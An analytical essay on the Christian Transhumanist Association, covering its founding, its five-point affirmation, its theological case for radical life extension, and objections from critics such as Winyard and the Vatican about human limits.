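# The Christian Transhumanist Association and its case for technological transcendence

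## What the association is and what its members affirm

The Christian Transhumanist Association (CTA) is a small American non-profit whose members hold that Christians should use science and technology to heal, extend and improve human life as part of God's renewal of creation. It gained legal recognition in Tennessee in 2014, and Micah Redding, a software developer and preacher's son, has led it since. Its members come from many churches. In *Transformative Theology*, its web page on doctrine, the CTA describes itself as "an association, not a denomination".

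### The ideas behind the name

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use science and technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in the 1950s for "man remaining man, but transcending himself". In 1998 an international group including the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a Transhumanist Declaration, and Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. *Humanity 2.0?* (2025), from the Australian Christian science organisation ISCAST, reprints Bostrom's later definition, which includes the aim "to greatly enhance human intellectual, physical, and psychological capacities". Enhancement here means changing a body or mind beyond what restoring normal health requires, so it would include an implant that let a hearing adult pick up ultrasound but not a hearing implant for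 a deaf child, which is treatment.

The association defines transhumanism more loosely than Bostrom does. Its page *Who We Are* calls it "simply a philosophy" that we should use science and technology to make the world, including humanity, better. By that standard, nearly everyone who approves of vaccines is a transhumanist, and the definition leaves out the contested question of how far to go past normal health. Bostrom's stricter definition is more useful here because Christian transhumanism is controversial only in that sense.

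In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes humans in his own image, and theologians have never agreed on what that likeness is. Some think it is a capacity such as reason or moral judgement. Others think it is a task, tending the earth on God's behalf, or a relationship with God and other people. The association leans towards seeing it as a task, which gives the tools for that task a place in the doctrine. It calls the image of God its "distinctive emphasis" and starts from a "creation mandate", the call in Genesis to create and cultivate life. Redding's own phrase, in an interview that the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters published in *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* (2023), is "creative and relational".

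Christians also hope for the resurrection of the body, in which God will raise the dead to transformed bodily life. Many churchgoers instead picture a bodiless soul leaving for heaven and the earth burning. Redding grew up with that picture. In Christianity Today's *Can Anti-Aging Treatments Offer Abundant Life?*, he recalls singing "I'll Fly Away" and concluding that curing diseases was a distraction from the gospel. Studying the Bible for himself, and reading C. S. Lewis and the New Testament scholar N. T. Wright, changed his mind. If the material world is good, he now argues, "we have to engage in the transformation of it".

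Theosis is the teaching, strongest in Eastern Orthodoxy, that humans come by grace to share in God's life without becoming God by nature. Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary and one of the association's academic advisers, sees a parallel between theosis and transhumanism. As ISCAST summarise his view, nobody attains theosis without Christ, but people should welcome human striving towards it and judge that striving by the good it does. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the association also traces the word "transhumanism" to Dante, who around 1320 needed a term for spiritual transformation. The association's own writers concede that the parallel with theosis is limited, since theosis, unlike gene therapy, is a gift of God. The newsletter essay *Theological Anthropology in Christian Transhumanism* says that technology may assist the journey towards likeness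 to Christ, but "only grace transforms".

### From a signup form to a board of ten

On 6 June 2013 Redding posted a signup form for anyone interested in forming a Christian transhumanist association. He followed it with a call for interest, which the Christian Transhumanist Association dates to 7 July in its published history and to 7 June on its wiki. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist writer, spread the call, and 24 more people signed a statement of interest. One of them was Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Mormon membership later became a matter of dispute. A discussion group opened that November.

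Work moved faster after Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor, joined the discussion on 29 March 2014. On 11 April he, Redding and Dorothy Deasy met by video to start the legal work. Tennessee recognised the association on 15 May, with Redding as executive director, Benek as chair, Deasy as secretary and Emily Redding as treasurer. About 14 founding members joined during a month-long membership campaign in February 2015. In October the association announced its first major donation, $1,200 to a project that makes infant warmers, and in December the federal tax authorities granted it tax-exempt status.

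Published accounts disagree about the founding date, mostly because they count from different events. Christianity Today gives 2013, the year of the form and the call. Peters gives 2014, and Religion News Service's *Should we live to be 500?* (2018) implies the same year by calling the association "four-year-old". It is harder to settle who began it. In his farewell *Letter from Our Board Chair*, Benek writes that he "initially called Micah Redding to see if he was interested" in founding the association with him, and that he always intended Redding to be its director. According to the association's chronology, Redding issued his public call more than eight months before Benek joined the discussion. Both accounts could be true if Benek means the legal organisation, but he gives no date for his phone call.

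In July 2017 Humanity+ accepted the association as an affiliate. *CTA affiliates with Humanity+* lists other affiliates, including the cryonics provider Alcor and the SENS Research Foundation, which looks for ways to repair the damage of ageing. Aubrey de Grey, a co-founder of SENS and an agnostic, gave the keynote at the first Christian Transhumanist Conference, on 25 August 2018 at Lipscomb University in Nashville. About 130 people attended, according to Religion News Service. The second conference took place at the same university on 19 October 2019. Its programme, *Science, Faith, Future*, covered the interpretation of scripture and included a talk by Liz Parrish, who had undergone an experimental gene therapy against ageing.

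The association lists no later conference. It announced *The First Christian Transhumanist Retreat* for 16 to 18 October 2026, in the woods at Nunnelly, Tennessee, with "fewer talks, more table". Its other activity is mainly online. On its *Connect* page, it names a Facebook group as the main place for discussion, and it also runs a newsletter and a podcast.

It is unclear how many people belong to the Christian Transhumanist Association. Its membership page gives no total and uses "member" both for people who join its email list for free and for voting members, who help fund the association and take part in its elections. In 2018, Religion News Service described the Mormon transhumanist association as larger and older than the Christian one. *The Leadership Team*, as it stood in March 2026, lists ten people, with Redding as president and the Australian engineer Jonathan Gunnell as vice-president.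 Three of the ten joined or rejoined the board in 2025. Redding has also chaired the board since 2017, so he has held both senior posts for most of the association's existence.

The best available description of the members is in the ISCAST paper, which calls for some caution because Gunnell co-wrote it. Most members attend mainstream churches, roughly 75 per cent according to an unpublished internal survey. The association also admits "cultural Christians", including atheists who find value in the teaching of Jesus.

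### The five points

A five-sentence text, the Christian Transhumanist Affirmation, unites the association's varied members. The board and an elected membership council drafted it over several months, consulting academic theologians, and opened it for public signing on 30 March 2016. In the post introducing it, the association called it "a living document" and said it did not want "legalistic agreement".

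Members first affirm that God's mission "involves the transformation and renewal of creation including humanity", and that Christ calls them to take part by "working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice, and death". Most churches already run hospitals and food banks, so the first four aims are familiar. A transhumanist and an ordinary churchgoer could interpret the last differently, because a person can work against death by vaccinating children or by trying to abolish ageing.

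The second point commits members to growth "along every dimension of our humanity", spiritual, physical, emotional and mental, and at every level from the individual to the world. It neither sets nor rules out an upper limit on growth. In the third, members affirm that science and technology express a God-given impulse to explore and are "a natural outgrowth of being created in the image of God". This is the most distinctive theological claim of the five because it makes technology part of what God made humans to be. The drafters took the fourth point from the two commandments that Jesus ranked highest, to love God and to love one's neighbour, which the founding group had already adopted as its statement of principle.

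The fifth point is the only one that connects technology with personal transformation, and the association has rewritten it. The *Christian Transhumanist Affirmation (2016)* states members' belief that technology, used deliberately by people who also follow Christ, "will empower us to become more human". In the present affirmation, it "can empower us to grow into our identity as humans". Changing "will" to "can" turns a prediction into a possibility, which is much easier to defend. "More human" also implies that humanity comes in degrees and that technology may raise a person's share of it, which is awkward for anyone who believes that a disabled newborn fully bears God's image. The new phrase, "grow into our identity", treats humanity as something already given that people mature into.

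Neither version promises a posthuman future, in which our descendants differ so much from us that they may no longer count as human. Peters pointed out that the older wording was "more human" and not "posthuman". He was still quoting the 2016 text years after it appeared, understandably, since the association's wiki dates the revision only as "2018?". The wiki doesn't give the association's reasons for the change either.

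The affirmation does not mention enhancement or artificial intelligence. It also omits the resurrection of the body, sin and the Trinity, which is one reason critics such as Winyard, in *Transhumanism*, find its theology wanting. In August 2026 the association's home page opened with the line "AI could remake the world—or end it", and the affirmation's five points appeared a little further down. Readers have to look elsewhere for the association's views on AI or on extending life to 150.

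### Three missions

The association has what it calls a three-fold mission, which it presents as its current understanding of the affirmation. In Redding's summary, which Peters reproduces, the theological mission is to explain what part science and technology play in the purposes of God and Christ. The faith-renewing mission is to show how the future can renew belief, and the technological mission is to advocate Christ's ethical vision for science and technology.

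The association set out its theological mission most fully in *Theological Mission*, a set of working notes from September 2022. The notes begin with objections the theology has to answer. Why should Christians expect radically different futures, when God might end history abruptly? Why should science and technology play a significant part in God's plans? And why expect human effort to succeed at all? The notes also list what Christians should adopt from secular transhumanism, including its "dynamic optimism" and its roadmaps to a thriving future. A five-point theology follows, with each point linked to numbered points of the affirmation.

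The five missions cite the affirmation's points by number, but the match is inexact. The first mission, that "we are made to imitate and become like God", cites points two and five. Point two is about growth and point five is about identity, and neither mentions becoming like God. A reader who already believes in theosis will find it there, but someone could sign both points without believing it. The missions therefore add to the affirmation as well as interpret it.

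The association aims its mission of renewing faith at believers who fear science and people who left the church over it. One of the short testimonies on its home page is from someone who gave up the faith over science and later found science "leading to an incredible future that validated Christianity".

ISCAST lists the fields of the association's technological mission as longevity, human enhancement, intelligence (both artificial and enhanced human) and ecology. The association endorses no specific technology in any of these fields. It wants the benefits to spread as widely and quickly as is practical, but accepts that the rich will get them first.

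### Who speaks for the association

Because the affirmation leaves so much out, it matters who endorsed each statement. The affirmation is the most authoritative source, because elected representatives helped to draft it and members put their names to it. Public drafts come next, chiefly the *(DRAFT) Statement on Radical Life Extension*, which the association circulated "for review and comment" before the 2018 conference. A draft is evidence only of what the leadership was prepared to propose to members.

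Web pages rank a little lower, though the order is arguable because some of them look more official than any draft. On one page, the Christian Transhumanist Association states "CTA's position" on longer lives, resurrection, AI and several other subjects. But under each heading it lists matters on which Christians may disagree, and parts of the page read more like advice to the association than a record of its decisions. On AI, for example, the association's "instinct should be hopeful but disciplined". According to the FAQ, there are "almost certainly a number of different opinions" among Christian transhumanists on any given subject.

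Talks, interviews and blog posts by the association's leaders, even Redding, are weaker evidence of its position than its web pages, but it is easy to give them too much weight by accident. ISCAST, for example, attributes the maxim "that which has not been produced cannot be redistributed" to "the view of the CTA", but its footnote cites a blog post by Gunnell. The affirmation commits members to work against injustice and does not mention redistribution.

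The academic advisers' scholarship is the richest source material, but it is the least binding on the association. Redding invited the advisers himself early on, and their council does not meet regularly. Not all of them are advocates. Peters shares Redding's view of humans as creative partners of God, but he describes himself as "wary" of transhumanism and thinks the movement is naive about the human capacity for evil.

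## The argument for using technology to extend and improve human life

The association's leaders make parts of its case in talks, on web pages and in a draft statement, but the association has not published the case as a single argument. The numbered version below is a reconstruction from those sources, and the association has not endorsed the wording.

1. God's mission is to renew creation, humanity included, and it opposes illness and death.
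2. Christ calls people to take part in that mission.
3. Science and technology express the image of God.
4. Healing is a Christian duty, and repairing the damage of ageing is healing.

Christians should therefore support technology that extends and improves human life when love of God and neighbour directs it. That includes radical life extension, lengthening healthy life far beyond today's maximum by repairing or preventing the damage of ageing.

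Anyone who signs the affirmation accepts the first three premises more or less as they stand. The fourth goes further than the affirmation, which does not mention ageing.

The association's texts also differ on how strong the conclusion is. *Statement On Radical Life Extension*, which the Christian Transhumanist Association circulated in 2018 and still labels a "stable public draft", proposes only that pursuing these technologies is "compatible with the highest values of the Christian mission". This is a weak claim, since many activities are compatible with that mission. Redding (2015), in *Why I became a Christian Transhumanist*, made a far stronger one, writing that religious transhumanists tend to see technological progress as "a religious imperative". The association's published position on longer lives is "In general, yes". "Should support" is a fair middle reading of these texts.

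### Death as an enemy

The first premise rests on a belief that the physical world is good. In *The Infinite Resurrection*, a talk on what resurrection meant to the first Christians, Redding (2016) contrasted them with the Gnostics, ancient thinkers who held that the physical world is evil and that the soul must escape it. Gnostics can explain suffering easily, he said, because they expect nothing better from matter. Redding admitted that people who believe God made a good world have no neat answer to the problem of evil. But they do have a reason to act, since suffering in a good world is something to overcome.

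He also concluded that if God will raise bodies, death is a tragedy and not a gateway to real life elsewhere, and that the living and the dead share one future, so people will face the results of what they did. Someone who expects to leave the world for good has little reason to plant a tree that will flower after his death.

Most of this is common ground. Winyard, one of the association's sharpest critics, also defends the goodness of the body against the Gnostics and calls death a tragedy. The dispute begins with the biblical texts about long life. The association relies most on Isaiah 65:20, in which the prophet looks forward to a time when "the one who dies at a hundred will be thought a ...". It reads the verse as a promise that humans will attain very long lives "in cooperation with God". In his chapter of the ISCAST paper, Gunnell argues that the prophet cannot be describing the final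 resurrection, because people in Isaiah's vision still work and die. He thinks such a world could be within reach in decades, or in a century or two.

The verse from Isaiah only partly supports the association's argument. Three verses earlier, God promises to create new heavens and a new earth, which makes it harder to read the passage as a forecast of medical progress. The people in it build houses and plant vineyards, but they do nothing to lengthen their own lives. A Christian can fairly conclude from the verse that long life is good and that God intends it, but the idea that humans cooperate in bringing it about is the association's inference.

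The argument from Genesis is weaker still. The association's draft statement says the biblical story suggests that human life "should extend to 120 years or longer". But Christianity Today interprets the passage to mean that early humans lived for centuries until growing wickedness brought the span down to 120. Redding replies that a lifespan lost through violence is "something we can regain through Christ". That is possible, but a reader could as easily take the 120 years as a maximum.

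### What taking part means

Gunnell supports the second premise with a contrast borrowed from the philosopher Dallas Willard. Some Christians preach what Willard called "sin management", in which the gospel is mainly about the individual's acquittal before God. Others preach the gospel of the kingdom, which requires believers to engage with the world and bring about some small part of God's reign. Christian transhumanists belong with the second group, and Gunnell describes their gospel as "practical, and results-oriented". Redding appeals to the commands that the first Christians applied to their own work: heal the sick, feed the poor, free the captives, and raise the dead.

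The three historical figures whom Gunnell presents as forerunners disagreed about how much of God's work falls to people:

- Francis Bacon (1561–1626), an early theorist of scientific method, thought that humanity lost both its innocence and its command of nature in the Fall. Faith could partly repair the first loss in this life, and the arts and sciences could partly repair the second.
- Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox thinker, wanted humanity to unite against death as its common enemy. He hoped that science would bring dead ancestors back to life, and he proposed to redirect military resources towards changing the weather and raising crop yields.
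- Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Catholic priest, thought that evolution was heading towards an "Omega Point" outside time, which he identified with the divine Word. The church hierarchy distrusted his ideas, and his main writings came out only after his death.

The Christian Transhumanist Association claims both Francis Bacon and Nikolai Fedorov as forerunners, but it still has to say whose view of salvation it follows. Bacon left salvation to God, while Fedorov thought humans should achieve much of it through engineering.

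Winyard objects to views closest to Fedorov's. He writes that human beings cannot accomplish their own salvation because "this is God's work exclusively". God raised Jesus by a miracle, and Winyard sees no reason to expect anything less for other Christians. He does not object to technology itself. Relieving pain is a way of loving one's neighbour, so the two great commandments give engineers a biblical warrant. He objects when people trust science to deliver what only Christ can give. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation, similarly argues that people cannot achieve their own redemption, though improving technology can be good.

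In Christian teaching, to be saved is to share in God's own life. This is a relationship of love, and nobody can manufacture or extort another's love, which is a deeper reason for thinking that salvation must be God's work. A machine that kept a woman alive for ten thousand years would not by itself bring her any closer to that relationship. Christianity Today cites a similar distinction from the philosopher Diogenes Allen between extended life, which people try to make for themselves, and eternal life, "a different kind of life" that they receive.

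The association accepts nearly all of this. Its *Christ and Transhumanism* says that "technology cannot save us" and that "only God raises the dead". Caleb Strom's *A Christian Transhumanist Confession* (2023), a sixteen-article statement of belief on the association's website, also denies that technology is a source of salvation, because human selfishness can corrupt even well-meant uses of it. Redding told a television interviewer that he does not think these technologies amount to "us becoming immortal"; God Reports' *‘Christian transhumanist’ engages scientists about the future* reproduces his remarks.

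Winyard's objection does not refute the premise if taking part means healing people now. It would succeed if taking part meant helping to bring about the resurrection, and the association is less careful on that point. Its published position is that resurrection is the work of God, but that God calls people "to participate in that work through Christ". It denies that humans can engineer the final resurrection "by themselves", which leaves open whether they could do so with God's help, a view close to Fedorov's. Strom even calls resurrection "an advanced form of technology", although he means God's technology.

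"Taking part" has definite content for the present, because anyone can check whether a person is healing the sick or feeding the hungry. The association's account of how such work relates to resurrection is modest: medical technologies "anticipate that promise in partial, fallible ways". But the phrase has no definite content for the final resurrection, because the association names nothing that a person could do to take part in that event and nothing that would count as overstepping. Some of its members use technological language about resurrection as a cautious analogy, while others want to build a new defence of the doctrine on it. The association allows both views.

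Gunnell takes a tidier answer from Ted Peters, who distinguishes the future that grows out of the present (*futurum*) from the future that arrives from God (*adventus*). Gunnell puts technology in the first and Christ's return in the second. *From San Junipero to Eternity?*, an essay that credits the association with affirming the renewal of the body, similarly says that the future Christians hope for is "not a mere outgrowth of historical processes". Redding's talk is harder to fit into this scheme because he described resurrection as "an ongoing organic process" that began with Jesus and spreads through his followers to the whole cosmos. If that is right, there is no clear line between curing a disease and raising the dead, and Winyard's criticism applies.

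The argument needs only the modest reading. If Christ calls people to heal, the fourth premise can supply the rest of the argument, regardless of who raises the dead. But on this reading, a longevity laboratory has the same religious standing as a hospital or a charity that digs wells, and no special role in the defeat of death.

### Why the image of God settles little

The third premise is prominent in the association's writing, but the argument depends on it less than on the others. Strom supports it by arguing that if nature is God's technology, then people imitate God when they make things, and their ability to do so is part of the divine image. Winyard finds the corresponding point of the affirmation commonplace.

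He is right that few Christians would dispute it, and it is a useful reply to those who think tools are unspiritual. But it gives no basis for choosing between technologies, because landmines are also a product of human inventiveness. The association seems to recognise this. It says that transhumanist projects belong to the human vocation "when oriented by love", so the choice has to depend on that condition.

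### From healing to a life of 150 years

The draft statement contains the association's fullest argument for the fourth premise. According to the association's account of the science, ageing is a buildup of damage that leads to disease. The body constantly repairs this damage as well as it can, and medicine helps it. Christ told his followers to heal. Radical life extension would take this work further by repairing damage before it becomes disease. The association expects this to result in "the indefinite extension of healthy, productive, relational life".

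*Why Christians Should Support Radical Life Extension*, a contributor's post on HuffPost's open platform, presents life extension as similar to ordinary medicine. Doctors already restart hearts and cut out tumours, so the post argues that it would be strange to object if they stepped in earlier. People would still die, but without the long decline beforehand. The post also points out that medicine has lengthened lives before. According to Christianity Today, average life expectancy in America rose from 49 years in 1900 to 78 in 2003. However, this precedent is weaker than it looks, because much of the gain came from fewer deaths among infants and children. That raised the average without giving anyone an unusually long life, whereas radical life extension would raise the maximum.

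Patheos' *Anti-Aging and the Christian* quotes the theologian Todd Daly, who asks whether there is anything wrong with hoping to live to 150. Suppose that a treatment clears the damage of ageing from the arteries, the brain and other organs, and that a woman takes it every ten years from the age of 60 and dies at 150.

Her first dose prevents a heart attack that would have killed her at 68. This seems morally no different from taking blood-pressure tablets, so a Christian who approves of the tablets should approve of the dose. At 100 she shows early signs of dementia, and the treatment removes them. A doctor who refused her would have to say that a treatable illness is not worth treating because the patient has lived long enough. By 130 she is older than anyone on record.

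Whether she has been healed or enhanced depends on what counts as normal health. If the standard is a healthy young adult, every dose is treatment because it restores her to that state. The later doses do more than restore normal health if the standard is a healthy person of her own age, though no single dose marks the change. In the draft, the association adopts the first standard when it equates "the restoration of health" with undoing the effects of ageing, but it gives no argument for doing so.

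Some of the evidence supports the second standard. Paola Sebastiani, who studies the genomes of extremely long-lived people, told Christianity Today that "aging is not necessarily disease" and that her team wants to keep people healthy, not to lengthen life. Richard and Judith Hays, retired professors of divinity and nursing at Duke University, note that the Bible never describes growing old as a problem. The association can accept both points with a small concession. It can support repairing the damage that causes illnesses without calling ageing itself an illness.

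A different treatment would be harder to defend this way. Suppose doctors altered the woman's cells to resist damage that even a healthy 25-year-old's cells would suffer. That is enhancement by either standard, and a duty to heal does not extend to it. Gunnell would still welcome it. He complains that conventional medicine aims at "managed decline", and he wants it to improve the body beyond what is natural. His precedents include iodine in salt and folic acid in bread, but these are poor examples because governments add them to prevent goitre and birth defects. A Christian might still support the cell treatment for the sake of growth, which the affirmation also endorses, but that would be a separate argument needing its own defence.

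A duty to heal does not oblige anyone to accept treatment, either. In the draft, the association says that life extension should give people more control over their care, so the woman could stop at any dose. Many believers might never start. In a study of university students reported by Christianity Today, those who scored higher on certain measures of religious belief were less likely to want their lives extended. In *The Ethics of Radical Life Extension*, Haker, Schweiker and colleagues (2021) wrote from Catholic, Protestant, Orthodox and "global ethic" perspectives, and all four theologians had serious concerns. They asked, among other things, what makes a life good and what longer lives would do to the Earth.

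The Christian Transhumanist Association agrees that more years are not enough. Its *Radical longevity and the future of health* says that longer life should deepen vocation, community and service. Gunnell thinks Christians have an advantage because a 500-year-old would need a purpose, and he doubts that a taste for consumer goods would supply one. He may be right, but this is a reason to live long lives well and does not show that anyone has a duty to provide them.

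### Who gets the extra years

Suppose each of the woman's doses costs as much as a house. The Christian Transhumanist Association has said repeatedly that it would object. In the draft, it calls for life-extending technologies to be "made available to all people". It rejects "immortality limited to the privileged few" in its published position on longevity, and favours "broad human flourishing, not elite escape" in its position on justice. Its FAQ says that Christian transhumanists most notably oppose any transhumanism that would "lift up some at the expense of others".

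These statements leave unclear whether everyone must have access from the start or only eventually. Hardly any new treatment would meet the first standard, while almost any would meet the second, because its makers can always promise that prices will fall. Gunnell clearly means eventual access. He cites mobile phones as proof that what the rich buy first soon spreads, and argues that some inequality gives people a reason to improve their condition, though he adds that society needs a solid safety net. Strom says Christians must ensure that social structures spread the benefits widely.

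The comparison with phones is bad because someone who waited ten years for an affordable phone missed only ten years of calls, while someone who dies waiting for an affordable longevity treatment loses everything it offered. The rich would also have longer to accumulate property and hold on to senior positions, which could slow the spread that Gunnell is counting on. The HuffPost contributor answers worries about the rich and about overpopulation by saying that new challenges are no reason to avoid doing good, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide which good to do first.

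Isaiah's verse mentions infants who live only a few days before it mentions the old, which suggests an order of priority that the association seldom discusses. The association's first major donation, to the infant-warmer project, followed that order. A longevity programme that drew money and doctors away from newborns would reverse it, even if all its treatments counted as healing.

The association says it is an open question which social structures would keep longer lives from deepening "inequality or stagnation", and it expects its members to disagree about markets, regulation and public funding. It has not said whether Christians should support a treatment that only the rich could afford for its first thirty years.

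## The objection that human nature has fixed limits, and the replies

Even if every longevity treatment were cheap, many Christians would object that God gave human beings a particular nature and that people have no business redesigning it. The two sides often talk past each other, because "fixed human nature" can mean at least three things:

- Fixed biology: God made the human body as it should be, so people must not alter its basic makeup.
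- God-given limits: people may treat and repair their bodies, but God has set bounds to human life, including weakness and death, and they should live within them.
- Permanent standing: every human being matters to God in a way that no alteration can increase or take away.

A Christian surgeon could replace heart valves every day, expect all her patients to die eventually, and believe that they matter equally to God. She would reject the claim that human biology is fixed, but accept that God has set limits on human life and that each person's standing before God is permanent.

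### Fixed biology

Hardly any of the association's better-known critics outright defend the idea of a fixed human biology. Gunnell, in the ISCAST paper, attributes this idea to fundamentalists, who he says believe that humans are exactly as God intended. His extreme example is the Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. The evangelical organisation CBMW (2025) comes close to defending it when it contrasts a Christian view of human origins as "sacred and purposeful" with a transhumanist view of them as "contingent, malleable, and provisional". But a purposeful origin doesn't rule out change, since God's purpose might include it.

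Ronald Cole-Turner replies that a theology is untenable if it treats human nature "as fixed and final" and says that changing it is impossible or always immoral. He bases this partly on evolutionary biology, which is a good basis for the claim. If human bodies have been changing for as long as humans have existed, nobody can pick out one stage as the version God wants to keep. He also argues that God's work of creating and redeeming belongs together and that God redeems by becoming human, so nobody should separate God's redemptive work from that of his creatures.

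The evolutionary argument refutes the claim that human biology is fixed, but it doesn't show that any particular deliberate change to it is wise.

A critic at Mind Matters (2022), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, cites Cole-Turner and warns that Christian transhumanists put human rights at risk if they cannot give a stable definition of human personhood, because people have those rights by being human. Someone who believes in permanent standing can reply that a woman with a brain implant or an edited gene was human before the procedure, and that nothing done to her afterwards cancels her worth. But this reply covers only people who already had that standing, so the critic is right that somebody has to say who has it.

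### Boundaries set by the Creator

Winyard defends God-given limits. He argues that even sinless people lived within a boundary, because in Eden, before Adam and Eve had done anything wrong, God forbade them to eat from one tree and warned them of death. He also cites Isaiah's image of people as sheep who have each gone their own way, ignoring even their need for a shepherd. He concludes that human freedom "can exist only within boundaries set by their Creator", and that people who cross them become slaves to sin. Transhumanists want to overthrow every limit, so in his view they defy those God has set "both morally and physically".

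Winyard points to the Ten Commandments and the Sermon on the Mount for the moral limits, but he gives no comparable list of physical ones. Death is hard to count as a physical limit because, on his own account, it came into human life as the penalty for sin and was not part of the creation that God called very good. He could reply that people may not remove a penalty God imposed on them. But pain and hard toil are penalties in the same story, and he is happy for engineers to relieve pain.

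His examples also come mostly from secular transhumanists. The most extreme is Terasem, a movement whose adherents expect to control the physics of the cosmos before 2600. The Christian Transhumanist Association replies that supporting longer lives "is not the same as denying our finitude or dependence on God". This is fair, since someone who lives to 150 still dies. But the association has not said where the limits are. It lists what would distinguish "faithful management from hubris" as an open question in its position on ecology, and it needs an answer for human bodies as well.

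Two Vatican documents from 2026 also address human limits. One is *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, by the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians attached to the Vatican's doctrinal office. Pope Leo XIV cleared it for publication in February. The commission calls the transhumanist quest for technological immortality "both naive and arrogant" and warns against dreams of an evolutionary leap by which people would in effect create themselves. It also says that nobody should resign themselves to all of life's limitations. It is clearest that human dignity is permanent, a gift that comes before anything a person does and that nobody builds or earns.

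Much of this criticism does not apply to the association, since Redding denies that technology will make anyone immortal. The warning about self-creation is more relevant, because Gunnell writes that God made humans able to transform themselves and calls "proactive self-enhancement" part of being human. His examples include spectacles and exercise routines. The International Theological Commission also thinks people have to shape their own identity, and describes this as a task that comes with the gift. The two sides disagree about how much of the gift people may change.

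Leo XIV himself went further in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a letter on artificial intelligence and the human person, which asks Christians to accept human limitations "as a natural and positive reality". In *'Magnifica Humanitas'*, a report on the encyclical's presentation in May, Bernardelli (2026) summarises the Christian claim as being that humanity is greater than its limitations only in Jesus. Accepting limits as good is harder to reconcile with transhumanism than merely tolerating them. Even so, a Christian could be glad of needing sleep and other people without being glad of Alzheimer's disease. Anyone who defends God-given limits has to say which ones are good, because the general principle does not identify them.

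D. Gareth Jones, an emeritus professor of anatomy at the University of Otago, tries to be more exact. In *The Transhumanist Vision* (Jones 2020), he accepts that existence has a "givenness" that reflects dependence on God, but he thinks this limits what people may do to themselves without ruling out all alteration. He describes a continuum from therapy, through better health and greater abilities, to the radical transformation of people into something else. He approves of vaccines and clean water but objects to attempts to make a new form of human being. He also thinks that Christians should seek perfection of character more than of the body, and that Christian transhumanism will prove "a distraction" to the extent that technology displaces reliance on God.

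Treating therapy and enhancement as a continuum makes Jones's position realistic but hard to apply. He admits that the border between the two has become blurred, and he gives no rule for deciding when greater ability becomes a new kind of being. His objection works best against people who explicitly say they want a new kind of being.

### An affirmation in place of a creed

Winyard separately objects that the association's members have to agree on very little. He asked some of them what becoming "more human" meant in the affirmation, and none could explain it. He considered two interpretations himself. In the first, people became less human in the Fall, and the Holy Spirit restores them without any help from technology. In the second, becoming more human means gaining new abilities, which Christians have been doing for centuries. The newer wording, "grow into our identity", avoids the phrase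 but leaves technology's contribution to that growth unexplained.

Winyard also objects that the association uses the affirmation in place of the statement of faith that other Christian bodies have. His article appeared in the journal of the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in science whose own statement rests on the Apostles' and Nicene creeds. Mormons cannot accept those creeds, so they cannot join the society. But many Mormons belong to the Christian Transhumanist Association, according to Winyard, and Lincoln Cannon sat on both its board and that of its Mormon counterpart. Their membership bears on the question of human limits because, Winyard says, Mormons believe God has a physical body and hope to become gods themselves. On that belief, people are supposed to cross the boundary between creature and Creator.

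Winyard suspects that Mormons joined to lend legitimacy to their own beliefs. Redding's *Transhumanism and the Christian Story* (2012), a talk to Mormon transhumanists, suggests a simpler explanation, which is that they were already discussing the questions that interested him. He called himself "the token non-Mormon" and said that he had approached some of them because he had found very little interest in these questions anywhere else.

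The Christian Transhumanist Association answers that it is a renewal movement within Christianity, that its breadth does not mean "doctrinal indifference", and that people should test its claims against Scripture, creed and tradition. It does not say which creed. If it means the Nicene Creed, some of its members could not pass the test. The association could consistently reply that it tests claims, not people. Still, Winyard is right that a member can sign the affirmation without accepting any particular doctrine of God, and so without holding any particular view of how far humans may come to resemble him.

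### Is "Christian transhumanist" a contradiction?

Russell Moore, who headed the Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission in 2018, told Religion News Service that an association of Christian transhumanists made as much sense as "a carnivorous vegan society". He said the Bible begins with humans in God's image and goes on to tell how God became human in Jesus. In his view, transcending humanity would go against that story at every point.

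Moore defends the importance of being human, which is closest to permanent standing. His argument succeeds against anyone who hopes to stop being human, but not against someone who wants to remain human and live to 150, unless "transcending" must mean "leaving behind", though Huxley's original phrase was "man remaining man". In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 9*, Ted Peters grants that "Christian Transhumanism" might look like an oxymoron to some people, and he suggests "Transhumanist Christianity" as a better description of what Redding has in mind. That name would make Christianity the noun, but it would not specify which alterations are acceptable.

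### Humanity as fluid and as indispensable

Redding has given two theological replies to this family of objections, five years apart, and they pull in different directions.

In the 2012 talk, Redding argued that Christianity and transhumanism share a view of humanity as "fluid and dynamic and always changing". In other ancient creation stories, he said, the gods made people to do their menial work, whereas in Genesis people share God's creativity. He said Abraham left a world where people thought of time as a circle and went towards a future he could not see. The first Christians, whom Redding called "the first transhumanists", then stopped defining people by birth or geography, and Paul wrote that there was neither male nor female, slave nor free, Jew nor Greek.

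Paul's words are poor evidence that human nature changes. A Greek who joined the church was still a Greek, and Paul meant that such differences no longer affected anyone's place in Christ, not that anyone's biology had changed. Redding later used the same words more fittingly, as evidence that early Christians believed in the full equality of every human being.

Redding (2017), *Christianity as Transcendent Humanism*, is a talk about the belief that Jesus rose to heaven with his human body. Some Christians had told Redding that Jesus must have discarded his body on the way up. He replied with an argument from Psalm 8, where the psalmist marvels that God has put weak and mortal people in charge of creation. Hebrews quotes the psalm to show that Christ outranks the angels, because God has promised the world to come to humans, not angels, and Christ is human. Humans do not yet visibly rule over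 everything, but Christians see Jesus, who shows what humanity is for. Redding said that if Jesus had needed to discard his body, humanity could not have lived up to God's purposes for it.

This is a good answer to Moore because it starts from the same belief in the incarnation and ends with a very high view of human potential. The International Theological Commission also begins from Psalm 8 and says that Christ overcomes human limitation, though by grace. The Xaverian Missionaries (2026), a Catholic order, quote the Commission's claim that there can be no "trans" or "post" that Christ's newness has not already taken in.

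But if being human is indispensable, humanity can be fluid only within limits. Descendants who changed so much that they were no longer human would fall outside the promise that Redding finds in Hebrews.

Redding could resolve much of this tension by arguing that human traits can change a great deal without affecting a person's permanent standing before God. Christians already believe something like this about the resurrection. Winyard himself says that the risen Jesus had a changed body, "enhanced" in the transhumanists' term, and he never doubts that Jesus was still human.

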